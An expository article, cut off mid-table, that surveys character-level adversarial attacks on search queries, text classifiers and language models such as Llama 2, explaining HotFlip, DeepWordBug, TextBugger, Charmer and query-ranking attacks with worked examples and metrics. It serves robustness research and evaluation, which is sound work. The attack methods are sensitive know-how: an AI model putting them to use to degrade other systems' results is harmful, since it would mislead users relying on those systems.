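# Character-level attacks on search queries and defences against them

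## Search queries, rankings and character edits: the basics

A character-level attack changes one or a few characters in a text so that a model fails on it while a person still understands it. Researchers first devised such attacks against text classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories such as spam and not spam. Search engines have a similar weakness, and ordinary typing errors are enough to trigger it. Zhuang and Zuccon (2021), in *Dealing with Typos for BERT-based Passage Retrieval and Ranking*, tested a retrieval model built on BERT, Google's 2018 language model, with the misspelled query "sydeny climate", which somebody had typed into a search engine. The model searched 8.8 million short passages, and the one that answers the query did not appear among the first 1,000 results. Across the whole test set, in which nearly every query is spelled correctly, the same model puts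 the relevant passage among its first 1,000 results about 94% of the time.

The swap in "sydeny" was an accident, but someone who wanted the search to fail could make the same swap on purpose or look for one that harms the results more.

### From query to ranking

A search engine gives each document a score for the query and sorts the documents by score. BM25, a long-established ranking formula, bases the score on the exact words that document and query share. For each word t of the query it adds

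idf(t) × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L))

to the document's score. Here f is the number of times t occurs in the document, L is the document's length divided by the average length, and idf(t) is a weight that grows as fewer documents contain t. The constants k and b control how much repetition and length matter; Singh (2026), in *Spelling Correction in Healthcare Query-Answer Systems*, set them to 1.5 and 0.75. If the word does not occur in the document, f is 0 and so is the whole term. A misspelled word therefore adds nothing, unless some document happens to contain the same misspelling. With "sydeny climate", BM25 has only "climate" to go on, and passages about the climate of Oslo compete on equal terms with passages about Sydney.

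BM25 also misses passages that answer the query in other words, for instance a passage about automobiles when the query has "cars". Dense retrievers address this because they do not need the query and passage to share a word. A dense retriever turns the query into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and turns each passage into a vector of the same length. The score is usually the dot product of the two vectors, found by multiplying their numbers pairwise and adding up the results. Training adjusts the model until queries score high with the passages that answer them. The engine computes the passage vectors in advance and stores them in an index, so at search time it only has to encode the query and find the passages whose vectors score highest with it. Because a single vector represents the whole query, an edit that moves this vector changes the score of every passage. BERT splits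 a word it does not know into smaller pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and this splitting causes much of the trouble dense retrievers have with typos, though one might expect it to help.

A re-ranker takes the query and one passage together and gives the pair a single score. It ranks better than a dense retriever but has to run once for every passage while the user waits, which makes it too slow for millions of passages. Search systems therefore often work in two stages, as described in *Robust Neural Information Retrieval*, a November 2025 survey by Liu, Zhang and colleagues. BM25 or a dense retriever first picks a small set of candidates from the whole collection, and the re-ranker then orders them. The re-ranker cannot recover a passage that the first stage missed. For "sydeny climate", the right passage was not in the first 1,000 results, so a re-ranker working on those results could not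 have helped, however well it handled the misspelling.

### Edit operations and edit distance

The four edit operations are inserting a character, deleting one, substituting one for another, and swapping two adjacent characters. Zhuang and Zuccon illustrate them on the query "search typo", which becomes "search tyapo" by an insertion, "search tpo" by a deletion, "search type" by a substitution and "search tyop" by a swap. The substitution produces another correct English word, so a spell-checker that only looks words up in a dictionary will not flag it.

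The edit distance between two strings is the smallest number of allowed operations that turns one into the other. Levenshtein distance allows insertions, deletions and substitutions, so swapping two adjacent characters counts as two edits. Cucerzan and Brill (2004), in *Spelling correction as an iterative process*, give the example of "donadl duck", which a corrector limited to a single Levenshtein edit cannot restore to "donald duck". Damerau-Levenshtein distance, in its usual form, counts a swap as one edit, so both "donadl" and "sydeny" are one edit from the intended word.

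Edit distance is a rough proxy for whether a person can still understand the text, which is what matters in an attack. "Log wood" is only two substitutions away from "dog food" but means something different. "Ditroitigers", which Cucerzan and Brill also discuss, is three edits from "detroit tigers", yet most readers will work it out.

A word of n letters allows 53n + 25 single edits: n deletions, n − 1 swaps, 25n substitutions and 26(n + 1) insertions. For "sydney" that makes 343, though a few produce the same string as another edit.

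### How often people misspell queries

Cucerzan and Brill, at Microsoft, estimated in 2004 that roughly 10–15% of web search queries contain errors. Search companies have since reported figures in the same range, with Google giving one query in ten and Microsoft's *Speller100* announcement giving about 15% for Bing. For the *Webis Query Spelling Corpus 2017*, annotators checked 54,772 web queries by hand and recorded alternative spellings for 9,171 of them, or 17%.

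Error rates vary more in specialised search. Kuznetsov and Urdiales (2021), in *Spelling Correction with Denoising Transformer*, cite earlier work that found errors in up to 20% of rare queries and in 26% of queries to academic search engines. Hagen, Scells and Potthast (2024), in *Revisiting Query Variation Robustness of Transformer Models*, give the 26% as the share for queries in general, which is probably too high. Singh reports a much higher rate, with errors in 64 of 104 questions that members of the public sent to the US National Library of Medicine. That figure is a poor guide to search traffic because the questions averaged about 15 words, which leaves more room for mistakes than a web query does, and because the errors include "precaution" where the corrected text had "precautions".

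*Nationwide analysis of medicine search behaviour and system performance* (Athauda-Arachchi, Athauda-Arachchi and Fernandopulle, 2026) examined 1.49 million searches on Sri Lanka's public register of medicines. About 85% matched a registered name exactly, 10% were one edit away, 3% were two away, and 2% were three or more away. The inexact matches include partial names as well as misspellings, and the register uses Levenshtein distance, which counts swapping two letters as two edits. Still, two thirds of the inexact queries were one edit from a match, which is some justification for experiments that change only one character.

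Queries contain more errors than ordinary typed text. *Parallel Spell-Checking Algorithm Based on Yahoo! N-Grams Dataset* (2012) puts spelling errors in typewritten text at 1–3%. If queries had the same error rate per word and errors were independent, only 3–9% of three-word queries would contain an error.

Real misspellings also cluster around a few forms. In the query log that Cucerzan and Brill used, "albert einstein" appears 4,834 times with the right spelling. The misspelling "albert einstien" appears 525 times, "albert einstine" 149 times, and the other fifteen variants they list 119 times in total, so a single swap of adjacent letters accounts for about two thirds of the listed misspellings. People who are unsure of a spelling tend to make the same guess. Typing slips vary more, and Google has seen over 10,000 variants of queries like "YouTube" that resulted from them. A log records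 what someone typed but not why, so we can't determine from these rates how many edits were deliberate.

### Measuring the damage

Most experiments on misspelled queries use the same few scores. The reciprocal rank of a query is 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant result. If the relevant page falls from rank 1 to rank 5, the reciprocal rank falls from 1 to 0.2. MRR@10 is the average reciprocal rank over all queries, with 0 for any query that has no relevant result in the first ten. Recall@1000 is the share of relevant passages that appear in the first 1,000 results. It matters because a re-ranker can only reorder the passages that the first search retrieved.

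The third score, nDCG@10, makes use of grades of relevance. Each of the first ten results contributes a gain, larger for a better grade, divided by log₂(rank + 1), and the total is then divided by the total for the best possible ordering. It punishes a fall within the first ten more gently than MRR@10 does, as one can see by following a query that has a single relevant passage:

| Position of the passage | MRR@10 | nDCG@10 | Recall@1000 |
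|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rank 5 | 0.2 | 0.39 | 1 |
| Rank 200 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Below rank 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The drop rate is the loss as a percentage of the score on clean queries. Suppose that a typo pushes the relevant passage from rank 1 to rank 5 for one query and leaves it at rank 2 for another. The reciprocal ranks add up to 1.5 before and 0.7 after, a drop rate of 53%. Averaging the two queries' separate losses, 80% and 0%, would give 40%, so the result depends on which calculation a paper uses. Hagen and colleagues instead report the plain difference in nDCG@10. A difference of 0.1 is a drop rate of 14% for a model that scored 0.7 on clean queries and 33% for one that scored 0.3, so whether a strong model appears to lose more than a weak one can depend on the measure.

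Most of the measurements come from MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages with about half a million training queries from Bing. Its development set, which researchers use for testing, has 6,980 queries of about six words each, and on average only one passage per query is labelled relevant. The scoring is therefore harsh, since another passage that answers the query equally well counts as a miss. The collection also contains very few typos, probably because its curators removed them, so experimenters have to add their own.

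Zhuang and Zuccon (2022), in *CharacterBERT and Self-Teaching for Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers*, built a smaller test set, DL-typo, from real users' errors. They took 60 misspelled queries typed by AOL users, and the annotators' corrections, from the Webis corpus. Insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps account for 15 queries each. They ran all 120 queries, misspelled and corrected, through seven retrieval systems, collected the first ten passages from every run and graded each passage from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfect). This gave about 64 graded passages per query, 14 of them relevant or better.

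DL-typo is a more realistic test but a less precise one. It has 60 queries, so a few odd cases can move the average, and its equal split between error types does not reflect how often people make each kind. Zhuang and Zuccon trained six of the seven systems. When they tested two dense retrievers from other groups, 20–30% of the passages in the first ten had no grade, which may make those retrievers look worse than they are.

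### Random edits, optimised edits and what an attacker knows

Zhuang and Zuccon make misspelled versions of the MS MARCO queries by picking one word of more than three characters at random and applying one random edit to it. When the edit substitutes a character, they sometimes allow only characters from neighbouring keys. In their later paper they also avoid editing very common words such as "the", repeat the procedure ten times and average the results. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) always substitutes characters from neighbouring keys, alters 10% or 25% of the words, and produces queries such as "when does the cannes film festival takr place".

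Researchers use random edits of this kind to imitate users' typos and measure average damage. The edits imitate users only roughly, because people often make the same mistake, such as "einstien", while a generator that picks letters with equal probability rarely repeats one. Many random edits also do little harm. For example, "what is durable medical equipment xonsist of", a test query used by Hagen and colleagues, still contains every word that identifies the subject. Another version of the query misspells "medical", which the search needs, as "mdeical".

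An optimised edit is the most harmful of those tried, so it measures worst-case damage, which can be much greater than the average damage from random edits. For example, a hypothetical query might have ten possible edits, nine of which leave the relevant passage at rank 1 while the tenth pushes it out of the first ten. Random edits give an average reciprocal rank of 0.9, and the model looks robust. An attacker who tries all ten edits will find the tenth and reduce the score to 0. A low drop rate on random typos is therefore weak evidence that a model can withstand deliberate edits.

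Research on search has tended to study typos and attacks separately. Liu and colleagues treat typos as one way users' queries differ from a model's training data, and they define adversarial robustness as stability under malicious changes to documents. A query edited to make the search fail fits neither category well.

How easily an attacker finds the worst edit depends on what the attacker can see. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how the score would respond to a small change in each part of the input and so help identify which characters to change. A black-box attacker sees only the search engine's ranked results, and perhaps their scores, and has to submit edited queries and compare the results. This is feasible for one edit to a short word, since trying every possible single edit to "sydney" takes 343 attempts. Two successive edits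 allow more than 100,000 combinations, so the attacker needs a way to decide which characters to try first.

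## How attacks on text classifiers choose which characters to change

Attackers of text classifiers face a larger version of this search problem, because a film review or a news item is much longer than a query. An edit can replace or delete any character, or insert a new one between characters or at either end, so a text of L characters has 2L + 1 places for an edit. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) counted an average of about 214 places per sentence in a test set from film reviews. With 55 characters to choose from, plus deletion, an attacker has roughly 12,000 candidates for a single edit and more than 100 million for two.

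Most attacks split the search into two decisions, where to edit and what to put there. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) presents a software library built on a similar division. The library reimplements 16 published attacks, each as a search method and a transformation that generates candidate edits, along with a goal and limits on which edits are acceptable.

To compare candidate changes, the attacker measures how close each one brings the classifier to a mistake. The measure is often the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the right label. The loss is 0 when the classifier is certain and right, 0.69 at a probability of 50% and 3.0 at 5%. The attacker raises the loss until a wrong label becomes the most probable. An attack's success rate is the share of correctly classified texts that it causes the classifier to mislabel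 within its edit budget.

### HotFlip: reading the best edit off the gradient

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, make both decisions with one calculation. Their attack is white-box and works on classifiers that read text character by character. Such a classifier receives each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every character in the alphabet, in which the entry for the actual character is 1 and all others are 0. Replacing the character a with b lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1. The gradient gives, for every entry, the rate at which the loss J would change if that entry rose slightly. The estimated effect of the replacement, which Ebrahimi and colleagues call a flip, is therefore

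change in J ≈ ∂J/∂x(b) − ∂J/∂x(a)

where x(a) and x(b) are the entries for the old and the new character at that position. This is a first-order estimate, meaning that it assumes the loss keeps changing at the same rate over the whole step from 0 to 1.

One of their examples is a news item about the 100th birthday of Soweto, which ends on "a mood of optimism". The classifier files it under World with 57% confidence. After a flip from "mood" to "mooP" it files the item under Science/Technology with 95% confidence. To see how the attack finds such a flip, suppose that the alphabet has only four letters and that the gradient for "mood" has these invented values:

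| Position | Current letter | m | o | d | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | m | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 2 | o | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | o | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 4 | d | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.5 | 0.7 |

The largest entry is the 0.9 for "p" in position 3, but the "o" already there has 0.8, so that flip gains only 0.1. Changing "d" to "p" in position 4 gains 0.7 − (−0.5) = 1.2, the most of the twelve possible flips. At 57% confidence the loss is 0.56, so the estimated loss after the flip is 1.76, or a probability of about 17% for the right label. The actual loss may be quite different, because swapping a letter is a large step and the gradient describes the effect of small ones. The attacker gets the whole table from one forward pass and one backward pass through the classifier, whereas measuring the twelve flips exactly would take twelve forward passes.

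The attack treats insertions and deletions as chains of flips. Inserting "p" before the "d" of "mood" changes position 4 from "d" to "p" and fills the empty position 5 with "d", and the attack adds up the two estimated changes. Longer chains would otherwise have an unfair advantage, so it divides each total by √(2N), where N is the number of flips in the chain. If changing "d" to "p" contributes 1.2 and filling position 5 contributes 0.3, the insertion scores 1.5/√4 = 0.75, which is lower than the plain flip's 1.2/√2 = 0.85.

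Each edit changes the gradient because it changes the classifier's input, so HotFlip uses a beam search. At each step, it keeps the ten edited texts with the highest total estimated gain, computes a new gradient for each, and uses it to find their best next edits. The number of passes through the classifier grows with the beam width and the number of edits, but not with the length of the text or the size of the alphabet.

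Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the attack on AG News, a collection of short news items in four categories. The attacker could change up to 10% of the characters but could not turn a word into another word in the vocabulary, since such an edit is more likely to alter the meaning. On more than 90% of the items, the attack made the classifier give a wrong label with at least 90% confidence. To produce a wrong label at 50% confidence, the attack had to change 4.2% of the characters on average, or about ten characters in a 40-word item. Flips made up about 80% of the edits, and deletions outnumbered insertions two to one. With flips alone and no confidence requirement, the attack succeeded on 98% of the items. Training the classifier on flipped texts lowered that rate to 69%.

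They also examined how edits affect the classifier's internal word vectors by listing the known words whose vectors were closest to each edited word's. One flip turned "local" into "loral", which was close to "moral" and "coral", and another turned "talk" into "taln", which was close to "tall" and "talent". A network that builds word vectors from characters produces a vector for any string, and an edited string's vector can easily be close to those of the wrong words.

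HotFlip needs a gradient for every character, which BERT does not provide because its input is pieces of words. Changing a letter can change how the word splits into pieces, and a gradient can only describe small changes to the input. Attackers who target BERT, or a commercial service that returns only its answers, therefore need another way to choose which characters to change.

### DeepWordBug and TextBugger: finding the important words first

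Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, put nearly all the effort into the question of where. Their attack, DeepWordBug, gives every word an importance score by submitting the text with and without that word and subtracting the two outputs. For the word "favorite" in "This is definitely my favorite restaurant", three of its scoring functions make these comparisons:

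| Scoring function | Output for | Minus output for |
|---|---|---|
| Replace-1 | the full sentence | the sentence with "favorite" replaced by an unknown word |
| Temporal head | "This is definitely my favorite" | "This is definitely my" |
| Temporal tail | "favorite restaurant" | "restaurant" |

A fourth function, the combined score, adds the head score to a weighted tail score to account for the words on both sides. The temporal scores suit recurrent networks such as the LSTM, an older design that reads text in order and can make a prediction at any point.

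DeepWordBug then works down the ranking and applies one of the four edit operations to each word, picking any new letter at random. Random letters are enough against a word-level classifier, because it has a fixed dictionary and treats every word outside it as the same unknown word. Gao and colleagues compare the roughly 8 billion possible strings of seven letters with a dictionary of at most 50,000 words, so a random misspelling almost never produces another dictionary word. When they compared the kinds of edit on an LSTM, the choice made little difference, though swaps did somewhat worse because each counted as two edits against the budget.

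With a budget of 30 edits per text, choosing words by the temporal tail score cut the accuracy of a word-level LSTM by an average of 68% of its original value across eight datasets. Accuracy fell from 90.5% to 21.3% on AG News and from 96.4% to 25.8% on a set of spam emails. Replace-1 worked best against a network that reads characters, cutting accuracy by 49% on average. Picking the words at random cut accuracy by 7% for the LSTM and 11% for the character-level network.

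DeepWordBug's limit of 30 edits is high for short texts. The attack makes all 30 even after the label has changed, so it can misspell nearly three quarters of the words in an AG News item, which has about 41. In the spam emails, which average 190 words, the share is 16%. The comparison with choosing words at random also looks too favourable to DeepWordBug. On AG News, changing random words lowered the LSTM's accuracy by only about one point, which is surprisingly little if most of the words had become unknown to the model.

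Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, spend more effort on what to put in. For each important word their attack generates five candidates, which they call bugs:

- a space inside the word, as in "wea k", for words shorter than six characters
- a deleted letter, though never the first or last
- a swap of two neighbouring letters, again leaving the first and last alone
- a substitution by a look-alike character or a neighbouring key, as in "fo0lish" with a zero
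- a different word with a similar meaning, such as "silly"

TextBugger works through the text one word at a time, tries five kinds of edit, which it calls bugs, and keeps the one that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label. It stops when the label changes or when the text's similarity to the original, measured by comparing vectors from a separate language model, falls below 0.8. One of the five bugs replaces whole words, so TextBugger's success rates do not measure character edits alone. However, Li and colleagues found that word replacement was among the bugs the attack used least.

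The white-box version ranks words by the gradient of the classifier's confidence with respect to each word. The black-box version submits each sentence to the classifier separately, discards those labelled differently from the whole text, and sorts the rest by confidence. It then deletes each word in a sentence in turn and measures how far the confidence falls. Starting with sentences saves queries on long reviews, where a few sentences express most of the opinion.

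On IMDB film reviews, which average 216 words, the white-box version succeeded against 87% of the texts that an LSTM had classified correctly, and changed 7% of the words. Changing 10% of the words at random succeeded against 0.8%. The black-box version had a success rate of 100% against Amazon's and Microsoft's sentiment services and 70% against Google's, compared with 68%, 56% and 44% for DeepWordBug. Against Amazon's service, it changed 1.2% of the words, or about three per review. In one review, putting a look-alike character in "Unfortunately", another in "terrible" and a space in "weak" ("wea k") changed the classification from 100% negative to 89% positive. These results describe the services as they were in 2018, and Li and colleagues reported the weaknesses to the companies.

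Some edited texts also work on classifiers that the attacker never queried. Reviews that Li and colleagues edited to fool their own models fooled five outside systems 15–31% of the time. That is far below the success rate of a direct attack, but the attacker doesn't need to query the target.

### Trying every edit inside a word

In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) try every permitted edit instead of ranking the words first, which is feasible because they permit few edits. The attacker may swap two neighbouring letters, drop a letter, add one, or replace one with a neighbour on the keyboard, but only between a word's first and last letters. Very common words and words of fewer than four letters stay unchanged. They took the rule about first and last letters from psycholinguistic work by Graham Rawlinson in 1976 and Matt Davis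 in 2003, which showed that people can understand text with jumbled letters inside the words as long as the first and last letters stay in place.

For an attack with one edit, they try the permitted edits until the label changes. For two, they keep the single edit that left the classifier least confident and try all permitted edits in the remaining words. The two-edit search can miss a harmful pair in which neither edit does much alone, so the real worst case may be somewhat worse than their figures. They tested four classifiers on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, whose sentences from film reviews are either positive or negative:

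| Classifier | Accuracy, no edit | One optimised edit | Two optimised edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM reading words | 79.2% | 58.6% | 40.2% |
| LSTM reading words and characters | 80.5% | 56.6% | 35.6% |
| LSTM reading characters | 70.3% | 32.6% | 14.0% |
| BERT | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |

A classifier choosing between two labels can score below the 50% expected from guessing, because a sentence counts as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly after every edit the attacker tries. For BERT, one edit overturned about half of the correct labels, and two edits overturned nearly three quarters.

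BERT is the most accurate of the four classifiers on clean text, but it loses far more accuracy under attack than the word-level LSTM. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to the number of different inputs an attacker can produce. For the word-level LSTM, nearly every misspelling of "beautiful" is the same unknown word, so if one does no harm, the others will not either. BERT and the character-level LSTM treat most misspellings as different inputs, so each misspelling gives the attacker another chance.

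The same reasoning fits the differences between kinds of edit, since those that give the attacker more options lower accuracy more. Inside the word "beautiful" there are 6 possible swaps, 7 deletions and, with 26 letters to choose from, 208 insertions. After one optimised edit, BERT's accuracy was 64% with swaps only, 59% with deletions only and 46% with insertions only. On a second task, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, its accuracy on 200 examples fell from 89% to 60% with one edit and to 31% with two.

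### Charmer: any character, anywhere

By 2024 many researchers regarded character edits as weaker attacks than word replacements. Methods that replace whole words could use gradients more easily, and defences such as the word recogniser that Pruthi and colleagues place in front of the classifier seemed to undo most misspellings. Abad Rocamora and colleagues disagree, arguing that the defences looked strong because their designers had tested them against attackers who followed restrictive rules, such as leaving the first and last letters alone. Their attack, Charmer, can change any character, including spaces and punctuation.

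Charmer first adds an empty slot before, after and between all the characters of the text, so "Hello" becomes a row of eleven positions. Every single-character edit is then a replacement in one position. Filling an empty slot is an insertion, emptying a letter's position is a deletion, and exchanging one letter for another is a substitution. To choose where to edit, the attack puts a space in each position in turn (or removes the space if there already is one), records the loss, and keeps the 20 positions where the loss is highest. It then tries deletion and every character of the alphabet in each of those positions, and keeps the edit with the highest loss. If the label has not changed, it ranks all positions again in the edited text and repeats the process, since the edit may have changed which positions are important.

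For the average film-review sentence, the attack runs the classifier about 1,330 times per edit (214 trials with a space and 1,120 with other characters), compared with about 12,000 for an exhaustive search. A faster version keeps only the best position and needs about 270 runs. Neither version uses gradients, so an attacker can run either one against any classifier whose scores they can see. The loss, which differs slightly from HotFlip's, is the score of the highest-scoring wrong label minus the score of the right one. The attack succeeds once this difference is no longer negative.

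Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran Charmer and the older attacks on the same models, with a budget of 10 edits for Charmer, or 20 on AG News. They also attacked Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023, in its version with 7 billion parameters. To use it as a classifier, they put the text between instructions and compared the probabilities that the model gave to the possible labels as its next word. SST-2 is the Stanford film-review set with two labels. The table gives success rates, with the average number of single-character edits in brackets:

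| Attack | BERT, SST-2 | BERT, AG News | Llama 2, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 81% (3.7) | 61% (11.8) | 51% (5.2) |
| TextBugger | 68% (6.0) | 51% (19.8) | 42% (9.0) |
| Pruthi and colleagues | 91% (2.2) | 90% (6.3) | not tested |
| Charmer, fast version | 100% (1.7) | 96% (4.9) | 95% (2.6) |
| Charmer | 100% (1.5) | 99% (3.7) | not tested |

On two other tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another and whether one sentence answers another, the fast version succeeded against Llama 2 in 94% and 97% of cases with about two edits. Llama 2 was therefore hardly any safer than BERT, despite being much larger.

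Only some of Charmer's advantage comes from its freedom to edit anywhere. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues made it follow the restrictive rules against an undefended BERT, it still succeeded on 97% of the film-review sentences, though it needed 1.9 edits on average instead of 1.5. The rules matter much more when a word recogniser is placed in front of BERT, because the recogniser handles poorly the edits that its designers had ruled out, such as a space in "asto nding". When allowed one edit anywhere in the text, Charmer overturned 64% of an undefended BERT's correct labels. It most often inserted punctuation marks, such as brackets, full stops and dollar signs.

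Rankings of the older attacks depend heavily on the test. Morris and colleagues attacked a word-level LSTM on SST-2 and found that DeepWordBug lowered its accuracy from 77% to 23%, while the attack of Pruthi and colleagues lowered it only to 59%. On BERT the order is reversed. The difference probably arises because the library's version of Pruthi and colleagues' attack limits how many words it may change, and because choosing letters carefully doesn't help against a classifier that treats all misspellings as one unknown word.

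### Whether people still understand the edited text

An edit counts as an attack here only if it does not also confuse human readers, and three of the five groups tested this with people. Ebrahimi and colleagues took 600 AG News items that the classifier had labelled correctly, edited half of them so that it mislabelled them, and showed all 600 to crowd workers. At least three workers labelled each item. Their median accuracy was 87.5% on the unedited items and 85.7% on the edited ones.

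Li and colleagues collected 3,177 judgements from 297 crowd workers on 500 original and 500 edited texts. The workers correctly labelled 95.5% of the originals and 94.9% of the edited texts. They also marked whatever looked wrong, and found 30% of the bugs the attack added, compared with 38% of the errors already in the texts. Inserted spaces were the easiest to notice, while workers usually missed a "1" in place of an "l". Pruthi and colleagues ran a smaller check on 50 edited and 50 unchanged reviews, and found that 48 of the edited reviews and 49 of the unchanged ones kept their sentiment. That is encouraging, but 50 reviews are too few to rule out that one edited review in ten loses its meaning.

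All three tests asked whether readers could still tell the topic, tone or sentiment of a text, which is easier than recovering every word. A reader can miss the word "charming" and still see that the review is favourable. Abad Rocamora and colleagues explicitly allow their attack to sacrifice a word as long as the sentence keeps its meaning. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), a study of models that connect text and images, prefers character edits because they preserve meaning better than word replacements, but it cites a case where changing one character produced a different word and made an image generator draw a different object. Short texts offer less protection, since such a change in a two-word query can replace half of what the user asked for.

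Automatic measures cannot replace human readers. Some researchers judge whether an edited text looks natural by its perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is according to a language model. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found a perplexity of 137 for "This film is good", 237 for "This film is bad" and 1,045 for "This film is goodd". By this measure, the sentence with the opposite meaning looks more natural than the one with a harmless typo. Their own measure of closeness, the similarity between two sentence vectors, is also automatic. Charmer's edited reviews averaged 0.90 out of 1, slightly below TextBugger's 0.91, even though TextBugger's contained four times as many edits.

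### Current language models as classifiers

Much of the recent work on language models and misspellings uses random edits, and its results vary widely. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on sorting voice assistant requests by what the user wanted, without any training on the task. Random typos lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by 1.3 percentage points, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 6.9, Qwen2-7B-Instruct by 11.7 and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 by 25.9. Qwen2-7B-Instruct was the most accurate of all the models on clean requests, so accuracy on clean text was a poor guide to robustness, as it was for BERT in 2019. Each figure comes from one random set of typos in 500 requests. A drop of 1.3 points is only six or seven requests, so another set of typos might change the order of models with similar drops.

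Typos seem to harm labelling less than tasks that need several steps of reasoning. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), a typo rate of 10% barely affected Qwen models when they were deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On mathematical problems, their accuracy fell from about 40% to about 27% at a typo rate of 70%. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested newer models on multiple-choice and mathematical questions rather than text classification, and found that larger models are also affected. Neighbouring-key errors lowered GPT-5.4's score by about 9 points on average in its standard mode and by almost 15 points with extended reasoning.

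All these figures come from random edits, so they measure only average damage. Worst-case damage can be far greater. Against Li and colleagues' LSTM, attacks that changed randomly selected words succeeded 0.8% of the time, compared with 87% for attacks that chose which words to change.

Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, tested deliberately chosen typos on a newer kind of classifier, the typed decision model, which takes a text, a question and a list of possible answers and returns a probability for each answer. Developers often let software act alone when the highest probability exceeds a threshold and send the remaining cases to a person. Brom found that a single typo can overturn a decision with a probability of 0.9999, so even a very strict threshold does not stop an attacker. A threshold that delivered the promised accuracy on clean text also failed to do so on text with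 ordinary typing noise. In exploratory runs, training on noisy text raised accuracy on such text without lowering it on clean text.

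## Carrying the attacks over to search queries

An attack on a classifier succeeds if it changes the label. A search engine returns an ordered list, and almost any edit to the query changes the order somewhere, so an attacker has to decide which changes count as success. *Explainable Information Retrieval* (2022), a survey, describes the usual aim as moving a document up or down the ranking by a relatively large amount.

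In most research on ranking attacks, the attacker edits documents. Liu and colleagues define the attacker's aim as ranking a chosen document as high as possible for a query while keeping its text close to the original. Editing a document changes only that document's scores, across all queries, whereas editing a query leaves the index unchanged and changes every document's score for that query alone. Researchers may have paid more attention to documents because it is clearer who gains from a promoted page than from a changed query.

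### Choosing a goal

The attacker's most direct goal is to push the passages that answer the query down the ranking. The ranking depends on how scores compare, so lowering those passages' scores is not enough. Suppose the relevant passage scores 82 and its closest rival 79. An edit that lowers them to 75 and 70 leaves the order unchanged, while one that moves them to 80 and 81 puts the rival first. The attacker should therefore maximise the rival's score minus the relevant passage's score, much as Charmer compares the highest-scoring wrong label with the right one.

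This requires knowing which passages are relevant. Test collections come with labels, but an outside attacker lacks them and can instead try to displace the clean query's results. *GraphRAG-LTM* (2026), a study of attacks on systems that retrieve text for a language model, does this using ranks alone. In a list of ten results, an original result counts 10 points if it comes first after the edit, 9 if it comes second and so on, and 0 if it has left the list. The attack looks for edits that lower the weighted total.

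An attacker who has the encoder but not the index can try to move the query's vector as far as possible from its original position. *Robustness in Both Domains* measures this move by the squared distance between the original and new vectors. A large move does not guarantee a different ranking, since it may raise or lower all the documents' scores together.

Other attackers may want to move one particular result. *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense* (2020) describes such an attack on image search, in which small changes to the query image raise or lower the rank of chosen images. These changes can also disrupt the rest of the list, so that a picture of a lamp returns shelves and toasters. One version of the attack is therefore designed to keep the other top results in place.

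Kendall's tau measures how far two rankings of the same items agree. It considers every pair of items and counts the pairs that both rankings put in the same order and the pairs that they put in opposite orders:

tau = (agreeing pairs − reversed pairs) / all pairs

Identical rankings have a tau of 1 and exactly opposite rankings a tau of −1. Four passages form six pairs. The table starts from the ranking A, B, C, D and assumes that only A is relevant:

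| Ranking after the edit | Reversed pairs | Tau | Reciprocal rank of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B, A, C, D | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| A, D, C, B | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| D, C, B, A | 6 | −1 | 0.25 |

In the second row, A loses first place, which matters to the user, but tau is still 0.67. In the third row, the irrelevant passages below A change order, which hardly matters, and tau falls to 0. Tau is convenient for an attacker because it needs no relevance labels, but a low tau only shows that an edit changed the ranking. MRR or nDCG can measure whether the results got worse.

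### Wu and colleagues' query attack

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Are Neural Ranking Models Robust?*, carried the character edits over from classifiers and compared eleven ranking models. They define a model's defensive ability against query attack as

E[ M( π( a(q), d, f ), y ) ]

Here q is a query, d its list of candidate documents and y their relevance labels. The attack function a turns q into an edited query, and the model f scores the documents for that query. π is the resulting order, M is a ranking score such as MRR, and E is the average over the test queries. The definition does not specify how a selects the edit. The worst case would be measured by replacing M(…) with its minimum over all permitted edits of q and then taking the average.

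Wu and colleagues used the same edits and restrictions as Pruthi and colleagues' attack on classifiers, so the first and last letters of each word stay unchanged. They worked with the document version of MS MARCO, which contains 3.2 million web pages and 5,193 test queries. For the one-edit set, they applied a random edit to a random word in each query. For the two-edit set, they repeated this on the edited queries.

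The models fall into four groups. QL and BM25 match words, while Prank, RankSVM and LambdaMART learn how to weigh hand-made features. DSSM, DRMM, Conv-KNRM and Duet are neural networks from before BERT, and the last two models build on BERT itself. The scores are MRR@100, which works like MRR@10 but counts results down to rank 100:

| Model | Clean queries | Drop rate, one edit | Drop rate, two edits |
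|---|---|---|---|
| QL | 0.222 | 30.7% | 45.4% |
| BM25 | 0.261 | 23.3% | 44.4% |
| Prank | 0.231 | 20.4% | 47.3% |
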